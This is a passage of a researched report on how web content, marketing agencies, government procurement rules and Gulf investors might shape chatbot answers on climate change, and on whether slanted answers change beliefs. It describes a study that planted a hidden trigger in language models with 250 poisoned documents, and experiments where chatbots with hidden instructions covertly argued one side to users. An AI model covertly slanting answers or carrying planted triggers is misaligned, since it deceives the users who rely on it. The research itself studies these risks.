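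Pages can also influence a model through its training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 specially written documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in a language model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The fault made the models produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase. The documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

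That result doesn't show that 250 blog posts could change what a model says about global warming. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so the planted documents were the model's only source on it, much as Germain's hot dog page was the only one on its subject. A false claim about the cause of warming would appear alongside millions of pages that contradict it.

Developers also pay publishers for content. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's deal to use the journalism of News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's newspaper group. His son James has criticised the group's climate coverage. OpenAI has similar deals with papers that cover climate very differently, including the Guardian, so the licences don't all favour one view. But they give large publishers a way to get their work into chatbot answers, and a university department or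 small research institute can't afford to negotiate such a deal.

### Agencies that work for oil companies

At least two marketing agencies offer generative engine optimization (GEO) specifically to the oil and gas industry. Bertram (2026), in *AI Visibility in the Energy Sector*, warns oil and gas companies that they are "losing control of their narrative". His firm, EWR Digital of Houston, describes a method meant to get AI tools to cite a client's pages in their summaries. Allstream Energy Partners advertises a similar service in *Amplify Your Online Presence*, along with more than 52 years of combined experience in oil and gas.

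Companies can also use software to monitor chatbot answers. Texta's *Oil and Gas AI visibility strategy* is aimed partly at public relations teams that want to track how chatbots describe safety incidents, regulation and companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, which many investors examine.

These sales pages show that the service exists, but they are poor evidence that it works. They also don't show what clients ask for. An engineering firm may only want chatbots to give the correct specifications for its pumps, and a company has a fair reason to publish a correction if a chatbot has exaggerated its accident record. No public document connects a named oil company's GEO campaign to a change in a chatbot's answer about climate.

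The oil and gas industry has ready access to advertising expertise. Ormesher reports that the campaign group Clean Creatives found more than 1,300 contracts between oil and gas companies and 802 advertising and public relations agencies in 2025 and 2026. Omnicom, the largest advertising group in the world, held 118 of the contracts through its subsidiaries. At least some of these agencies have probably considered chatbots, since people now form impressions of companies partly through them.

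Some older sponsored content may already be reaching chatbots by accident. Drilled and DeSmog's *Readers for Sale* describes articles and podcasts that the commercial studios of major news organisations produced for oil clients. In 2020 and 2021, the *Washington Post*'s studio ran a series for the American Petroleum Institute, including a piece that presented gas as a necessary partner for renewable energy. Readers can see that such a piece is sponsored if the label is prominent enough, but a chatbot summarising it might cite the *Post* and omit the label, making the advertisement look like journalism. This is only a possibility, but researchers could easily test it by asking chatbots questions that match the content of a few dozen sponsored pages.

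### Did Russian websites "groom" chatbots?

The best-studied suspected attempt to influence chatbots through web pages is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites produce millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for software. Publishing web pages to influence chatbots became known as "LLM grooming".

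In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Newspapers around the world presented this figure as a sign that the grooming had worked.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and other researchers in Manchester and Bern objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

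Their explanation is the "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked. If chatbots cited Pravda sites equally often in answers to all the questions, these three should have produced about eight of the 34 citations, but they seem to have produced none. Fourteen citations came from NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 came from questions that Alyukov and colleagues had written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia.

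This is persuasive evidence about retrieval. Chatbots usually don't choose the Pravda sites when other sources are available, and ordinary users seldom ask the narrow questions that lead to them. When a chatbot did cite one, it generally treated the claim with caution, but about a third of those cautious answers created false balance by presenting the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

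The study provides less evidence about training. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim included a Pravda link. Most of the 21 came from Gemini, whereas nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The 17 answers without a link might reflect the model accepting the question's premise or repeating material from its training, which leaves no link. Counting citations can't distinguish between the two. The test was also small, and was run on one day and in English.

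The two explanations overlap. If a website invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia, reliable outlets will have published nothing about it because nothing happened. The false story therefore creates a data void and fills it at the same time, perhaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. The disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the problem is manipulation, developers should block the network, but if it is a shortage of good sources, blocking one set of sites will leave the gap open for others to fill.

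The number of independent sources on climate change varies by question. Thousands of papers, newspapers and government pages cover the cause of warming, so a network of false sites would struggle to displace them. But hardly anyone except the company involved may have written about whether a particular carbon capture plant works, how much methane leaks from one gas field, or what happened to a company's 2021 pledge. Meta AI's flattering description of TotalEnergies looks like an example of this, and Grokipedia's appearance in other chatbots' answers about obscure subjects may have a similar cause. An oil company that wanted to influence chatbots would get far more for its money by writing about its own projects than by disputing the greenhouse effect, and it could do so without publishing anything false.

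## Pressure from government customers and oil-state investors

An oil company can seek more favorable answers from chatbots by publishing web pages and hoping the chatbots find them, but government customers and large investors can press developers directly. A government that buys chatbots for its staff can write what it wants into the contract, and a large investor can raise its wishes with the people who run the company. Since July 2025, the United States government has been writing rules on how the models it buys should treat contested subjects. Gulf state funds, whose money comes from oil and gas, have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

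Nobody has shown that government customers or oil-state investors have changed an AI system's answers about climate change. But the US government has put its demands in writing, so outsiders can at least work out how those demands might affect the answers.

### A risk guide without climate change

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the Trump White House told NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, to remove every mention of climate change, misinformation and diversity programmes from its AI Risk Management Framework.

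The framework is a voluntary guide from 2023 that organisations use to identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. Deleting words from it doesn't alter any model. It also had less to delete than the instruction implies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework's environmental passages are about the harm AI itself may do, and one recommends that organisations assess and document the environmental impact of training their models. Removing that advice would weaken the case for disclosing AI's own emissions but would have little bearing on how a chatbot explains global warming.

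Global Witness described the change as Trump declaring that the risk of AI misinforming people about climate change "should not be mitigated". The plan does not go that far, but a company following the revised guide would get no reminder from NIST to check for the problem.

NIST has been slow to make the revision. In August 2026 its web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* still described a new version as in progress and listed the White House's instruction among its tasks. On 9 December, more than 16 months after the instruction, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor for public comment, under the name SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers).

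### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the plan. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

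Trump directed his budget office to let companies meet the neutrality rule by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore keep an opinionated instruction if it disclosed it, but a secret instruction to cast doubt on climate science or to exaggerate the danger of climate change would break the order.

The order does not mention climate change. Its examples of bias concern race and gender, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. The model appears to be Google's Gemini. Google apologised for those pictures in 2024 and suspended the feature that made them. At the signing, Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported.

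The administration argues that developers had already imposed views on their models, so a customer who refuses to buy those models is declining to pay for politics rather than introducing it. The Gemini pictures support this argument, because a developer's preferences did distort historical facts. On climate, the administration could cite the GPT models that overstated the IPCC's findings and the models that always reported being "very" or "extremely" concerned. It also says in the order that it is reluctant to regulate models that private customers use.

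Critics reply that a purchasing rule can impose views too. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the large AI companies in July 2025 that the order would give them a financial reason to avoid answers that upset the administration. The order's wording gives this criticism some support, since the only "dogma" it names is one held by the president's opponents.

Both sides of the dispute over the cause of global warming can quote the same definition. A plain reading of "scientific inquiry" favours the IPCC's conclusion that humans are the cause. But Trump calls global warming a hoax, and an official who regards the evidence as contradictory could ask for AI systems to express more "uncertainty".

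### What reached the contracts

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued guidance to agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and to give their staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

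Vought required agencies to ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. Agencies can ask for more if they think the use calls for it, including the system prompt, the filters on the model's output, the results of bias tests, and any training that affects factual accuracy. He suggested that models serving the public may need this closer look. Agencies increasingly use language models to communicate with the public and widen access to information, according to a Lawfare analysis of the guidance.

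Agencies then wrote their own terms. The most detailed are in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a first draft of its own clause in March and a second in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compare the two drafts in detail in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The final version took effect on 19 October.

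| Rule | What the seller must do | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Not intentionally build in ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can see them | The agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Ensure that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | The department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract |
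| GSA draft, June 2026 | Not intentionally add ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts | GSA can suspend the model until the seller fixes it, or end the contract |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | The government can suspend the model at any time |

GSA weakened the neutrality requirements in its AI clause because companies objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" when someone else built the model.

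In October GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its AI contract clause, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Sellers must also report within seven days any material change that substantially increases bias or makes a model less truthful. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

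The Energy Department's clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations manage its sites. Those contracts cover nearly all of the national laboratories, including those that build climate models. The department said applying the rules to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

### Neutral between which viewpoints?

Trump's order prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas". The Energy Department's clause goes further, requiring default answers that do not disadvantage any "viewpoint". The belief that the sun is causing today's warming is a viewpoint, and an accurate answer disadvantages it. The clause also requires factual, grounded answers, so the two requirements conflict on this question, much as "truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" did in xAI's account of Grok.

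Which half prevails depends on how officials test the models. Vought and the Energy Department both mention prompt pairs, in which a tester makes the same request from opposite political sides and compares the replies. One pair might ask for the best case for a carbon tax and the best case against it. If the model writes three paragraphs for one side and one sentence for the other, it is probably biased. This test works well for carbon taxes, but if the pair asks the model to explain why people are causing global warming and then why they are not, two equally confident replies get a perfect score for symmetry even though the second misinforms users.

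A few pairs like that would not matter much in a large test. If five of 150 pairs concerned the cause of warming, a model that answered all five accurately and was otherwise perfectly symmetrical would still score almost 97%. But sellers may not know which pairs are in the test. Both GSA drafts let the government keep its tests secret, according to Letson and colleagues. Secrecy stops companies from training for the test, but it also gives a company worried about its score a reason to make its model symmetrical about everything.

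Officials must also decide which sources are reliable. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report in which five researchers, including Judith Curry, argued that warming might do less economic damage than is commonly believed. More than 85 scientists, organised partly by Andrew Dessler, responded that the report misrepresented the research. A department official judging whether a model is "truth-seeking" could compare its answers with the IPCC's assessment or with the department's own report, and the contract does not specify which. There is no public sign that any official has faced this choice.

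The government can also influence chatbots without a contract, through its own web pages. In mid-2025 it took down the site that hosted the national climate assessments. That December, news organisations reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had removed human activity from its page on the causes of climate change and left natural causes such as volcanoes and changes in the Earth's orbit. Chatbots tend to treat government agencies as authorities, so one that retrieved the new page might repeat its account and cite the agency. Thousands of other pages give the correct cause, which limits the damage. The assessments are harder to replace, because they described how warming was expected to affect particular American regions.

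### Have developers changed anything?

Several developers have worked on political bias since 2025, but none has announced a change to its climate answers. Meta said in April 2025, three months before the order, that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove the bias from its own. In October, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions and reported that its GPT-5 models did better than earlier ones. Anthropic published a test of 1,350 prompt pairs in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its test as a response to the order. Vought recommended prompt pairs a month after Anthropic published its test, so the government may have borrowed the method from the industry.

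The order does not explain the best-known shift in climate answers, because Grok was already hedging about the threat of climate change in April 2025, before the order existed. Global Witness ran its test that November, after the order but before the budget office's guidance, and had no earlier answers to the same questions for comparison. In that test, Meta AI gave sound information to both invented users. A year later, the best models in UNESCO's audit still got most textbook climate questions right. This makes a large effect on basic facts unlikely, although the audit could have missed a change in emphasis or tone.

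Civilian contracts have also involved little money. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. The Defense Department's contracts were much larger, worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

The government has shown that it will use its position as a customer to pressure AI developers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies received an order in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused. About a month after the order, a federal judge temporarily blocked it. The dispute had nothing to do with climate change, but other companies could conclude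 from it either that a developer can refuse the government or that refusing is expensive.

If a developer did adjust its model's climate answers for the government through post-training, the change could also reach the public, because developers do not usually train an entirely separate model for each customer. A system prompt written for federal staff would affect only the federal product. The Energy Department's clause allows for both kinds of change, since it lets the department demand "model or configuration adjustments" when it finds bias.

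The new rules create some of the records that would expose such a change. These include a seller's notice of a material change, a system prompt supplied to an agency, a federal employee's complaint about a climate answer, and the department's demand for a remedy. Journalists could request these records under freedom of information law to find out who asked for what, though companies would probably claim that some are trade secrets.

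Researchers could put the same climate questions to the federal and public versions of a chatbot, and to the versions from before and after a contract. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false balance from 3% of answers to 8%, they would need about 320 answers from each version. If such a rise followed a demand with a known date, it would be strong evidence of influence, as the match between xAI's prompts and Grok's political answers was.

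### Gulf money in AI developers

The Gulf funds have published no comparable list of demands. They have bought shares, mostly alongside dozens of other investors, and the companies rarely disclose how much each investor paid. The main purchases that companies or courts had made public by early 2026 were these:

| Developer | Investor | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | March 2024 | About $500 million |
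| OpenAI | MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund | October 2024, and later rounds | Undisclosed part of a $6.6 billion round |
| xAI | Kingdom Holding, a Saudi company partly owned by the state's Public Investment Fund | By December 2024 | About $800 million in total |
| xAI | MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman | December 2024 | Undisclosed parts of a $6 billion round |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | September 2025 | Undisclosed part of a $13 billion round |
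| Anthropic | MGX | February 2026 | Undisclosed part of a $30 billion round |
| xAI | Humain, the Public Investment Fund's AI company | February 2026 | $3 billion |

Mubadala set up MGX in 2024 with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Humain has the most direct link to oil, because Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, announced plans in October 2025 to take a minority stake in it.

None of these purchases appears to have come with a seat on the developer's board. The Anthropic shares that Mubadala bought from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX carried no votes and amounted to a little under 3% of the company at the time. Humain paid $3 billion for about 1.3% of xAI. When SpaceX took over xAI, that stake became roughly a quarter of 1% of the combined company, which Musk controls. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic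 can choose most of Anthropic's directors. On paper, a Gulf fund therefore could not order any of the three developers to change an answer about oil.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a less formal kind of influence. In 2024, when FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025, *Wired* published a message from Amodei telling staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

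He also warned that the implied promise of more money in later rounds could give such investors soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. His answer was to accept purely financial investments and refuse any other requests.

Amodei's warning is useful because he has every reason to play the risk down. It suggests that investors' influence comes from a developer's need for more funding rather than from votes or board seats. A company that expects to need another $10 billion within a year may avoid annoying a fund that could provide it, even if the fund never mentions climate. But the same argument applies to every large investor, and these rounds also included American technology companies and pension managers with other interests. A fund that owns 1% of a developer would also lose money if customers found out that the chatbot was defending oil exporters.

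These governments would be unlikely to want outright denial of climate change. The United Arab Emirates hosted the COP28 climate conference in 2023, where countries agreed to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. The conference's president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran the state oil company, Adnoc. Shortly before it began, he said there was "no science" indicating that phasing out fossil fuels was what would hold warming to 1.5°C, and he later complained that reports had misrepresented him. Saudi negotiators have long preferred to talk about cutting emissions rather than oil use, which leaves room for carbon capture. A chatbot that served these interests would affirm that climate change is real but favour carbon capture, or describe Adnoc's climate plans in the company's own words.

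Mainstream chatbots already give similarly flattering answers about TotalEnergies and BP, with no known payment, so a flattering answer about Adnoc would prove very little by itself. A better test would compare answers about Adnoc, Aramco and QatarEnergy with answers about oil companies from elsewhere, such as Equinor or Petrobras, before and after a Gulf fund invested. If OpenAI's answers became more favorable to Adnoc alone after October 2024, and Google's did not, it would be reasonable to suspect the investment. But Adnoc might also have improved its website that month, and the comparison with Google's chatbot would help rule that out only if it retrieved the same pages. Proof would require a document, such as a side agreement with the investor, a message to the company's staff, or a changed guideline for raters, and none has come to light.

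### Models built in the Gulf

A Gulf state can own an AI developer as well as invest in it. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and a G42 company developed Jais with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, which runs Humain's chatbot, and Qatar has Fanar. The developers of these models would know their government's views on oil without being told by an investor.

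Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how these models answer questions about climate change or Gulf oil companies. *Arabic Mini-ClimateGPT*, a 2023 paper from the Abu Dhabi university, comes closest. The university's researchers further trained Vicuna, an open model from American universities, on more than 500,000 Arabic instructions about climate and sustainability. ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated the new model's answers above Vicuna's in 88.3% of cases. Human experts preferred the new model to several other open models 81.6% of the time.

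That is evidence that at least one Gulf state university is trying to improve Arabic answers about climate rather than suppress the subject. But the researchers measured the quality of answers and did not test for a slant towards oil producers. A model could explain the greenhouse effect very well in Arabic and still repeat claims from Aramco's press releases.

Such a test would be easier to run on these models than on ChatGPT. Anyone can download versions of Falcon, Jais and ALLaM, so researchers could question the model without the company's system prompt or search tools, then compare its answers with the public chatbot's. A slant only in the chatbot's answers would suggest that its instructions, search tools or filters were responsible. If the downloaded model showed the slant too, researchers would still have to separate the effect of the developer's choices from that of the Arabic training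 text, much of which comes from media in oil-exporting countries. Asking Jais and a Western model the same questions in Arabic and English would help, because a slant that appeared in both models, but only in Arabic, would probably come from the training text.

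## Whether slanted answers change what people believe

A slanted answer does little harm if nobody believes it. A direct test would be to give some people a chatbot that slants its climate answers and others an ordinary one, then compare their beliefs months later. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes from studies of chatbots that argued for the scientific consensus or pushed a view on another subject.

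### Conversations with climate sceptics

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes a study in which more than 3,000 people talked with GPT-3 about climate change or Black Lives Matter in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed (10%) and worry about the economic effects of climate policies (8%). The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a conversation with a model that tried to address the reservation, a conversation about something unrelated, or a short text on the scientific consensus.

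The tailored conversation made people substantially less convinced of their reservation, while the consensus text did not. It worked on Republicans too, though less well than on Democrats and Independents. It also raised donations to a climate charity more than the text did, but changed general attitudes to climate change only slightly.

*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports experiments with 949 and 333 people. Sceptics who had a short conversation with ChatGPT became slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to act. But the effect on scepticism itself was inconsistent and did not last, and extending the conversation from three rounds to six had no additional effect.

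These results can be reconciled, because a tailored conversation can weaken one objection, such as the idea that the sun is causing global warming, and leave the person's general outlook almost unchanged. Similarly, a slanted chatbot could probably get someone to believe a claim about solar cycles more easily than it could make a sceptic of someone convinced that humans are causing climate change.

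AI can also influence people by changing what they read. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) used AI to edit headlines, which changed what sceptics chose to read. Those who engaged with climate science as a result moved towards the consensus. The researchers see promise in the method when used by "well-intentioned actors", but others could use it to draw readers away from the science.

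People also differ in how much they trust a chatbot about climate change. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had US adults check climate claims with ChatGPT and rate the credibility of both the claims and the replies. The ratings depended mainly on the person. People who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the issue, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. A positive tone and richer content in the replies also went with higher credibility ratings.

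These are correlations, and everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, whose climate answers usually follow the scientific consensus. A sceptic who rated the answers poorly may have disliked their content rather than distrusted chatbots. The same person might have found Grok's hedging in 2025 believable.

### Models that argue for falsehoods

No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot argue against the scientific consensus on climate change. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The model could raise or lower participants' belief in the theory.

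The researchers chose undecided people to make the comparison fair, so the result may not apply to people with firm views. Afterwards, they told participants that the model had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. Someone using a slanted chatbot at home would not get that correction.

An experiment that used real climate disinformation, but no chatbot, had a similar result. *Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements* reanalysed data from 1,721 people in 12 countries, some of whom had read twenty false or misleading statements about climate, and concluded that reading them made conservatives worse at telling true statements from false ones. Twenty is a lot to read in a row, but a long argument with a chatbot could contain as many.

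Accurate answers don't seem to protect people against later falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in false claims but did not lastingly improve people's ability to judge claims for themselves. If that holds for climate, someone who had received accurate answers for a year would have little defence against slanted ones if the developer changed the system prompt.

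### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

Early experiments suggested that covertly slanted models could have sizeable effects. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the beliefs they reported in a survey afterwards.

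*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without being told which. The participants discussed obscure political topics with it and divided up a city's budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, although the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed it.

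About 81% of first questions on the obscure topics were phrased like "What is covenant marriage?" People also ask chatbots about climate change this way, to learn rather than argue. But far more people already have an opinion on climate change than on covenant marriage.

Jakesch and Fisher both gave people a subject to discuss and measured opinions soon afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who could use a chatbot for whatever they liked. They built a service resembling ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

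For 1,422 participants, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 participants used the chatbot without the instruction. The researchers had assigned 632 of these to talk once, during the final survey at the end of the eight weeks, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy. Of those, 514 answered the survey and had the conversation.

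| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for or against $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was just large enough to detect across the full set of questions, but it could have been zero on the single question about $1,500 a month.

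One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

But the effect was also small among people who heard the argument in at least one conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations for them, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

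The covert group was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment. Velez and colleagues infer that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which would risk detection and lost customers.

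The experiment differed from real use in some ways. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, warned them beforehand that they might see persuasive material, and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. On the other hand, they used only a restrained system prompt, whereas a determined company could also use post-training or favour certain sources.

A more important difference for climate is that people may ask a slanted chatbot about the subject directly, as they did when Grok gave its hedged answers in 2025. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, they randomly assigned 4,423 people to a model with one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when social media came up, and paid them to discuss it. One instruction asked for a balanced account of social media's effects on mental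 health. The other told the model to argue that the effects were good, not to volunteer any harms, and to word its web searches to find favourable studies.

The second instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income and five times as much as the covert remarks. It also made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this effect was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks later. Campaigns against climate policy have long targeted beliefs about what scientists think, as KICLEI did with its "0.3 per cent consensus".

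Velez and colleagues did not preregister this test, and research on social media and mental health is much more divided than research on the cause of warming. Still, the test is probably the best available guide to how a slanted climate answer would affect somebody who asked for one.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

A chatbot that argues openly can be more persuasive than people who argue professionally. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. All 56 had paid preparation time and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another test, people could give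 any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a Claude model raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

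That fits earlier work on why AI conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* describes experiments in which models weakened a belief when they offered evidence against it, but not when they tried to persuade without evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) applies this approach more widely, removing one part of the conversation at a time, including the dialogue itself.

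Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims a chatbot made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so arguing for the truth may give a chatbot less of an advantage than expected. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants felt the chatbot had lied. A model arguing against the scientific consensus on climate change would have plenty of claims to draw on from decades of sceptical writing.

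*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that rewarded its model in training for changing minds could therefore get more false claims from it, even if it never asked for them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that this research covered nearly 77,000 people, 707 political issues and 19 models, and that chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions. That could matter for climate because American doubts about warming are concentrated on the right, but the finding concerns politics in general.

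*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.01 checkable claims per message in 1,500 conversations, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 research, probably because it used a more recent model. It also found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it was meant to persuade them. This seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' result, but an explicit warning may work better than a private suspicion. The finding also contrasts with evidence that "Sponsored" labels made little difference when a chatbot promoted books.

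Some developers' models are also more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A developer's power to mislead the public about climate therefore depends on how persuasive its models are as well as how slanted their answers are.

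### What one point means for 100 million users

If a developer gave a chatbot with 100 million users a covert instruction that worked as well as the one in Velez and colleagues' main experiment, the same 1-percentage-point shift would put a million more people on the side the developer favours. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 million people moving the other way to 3.7 million moving as intended.

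A million people is a lot, and Velez and colleagues point out that effects this small could matter in a close election. But the estimate of a million is unreliable, even setting aside its statistical uncertainty.

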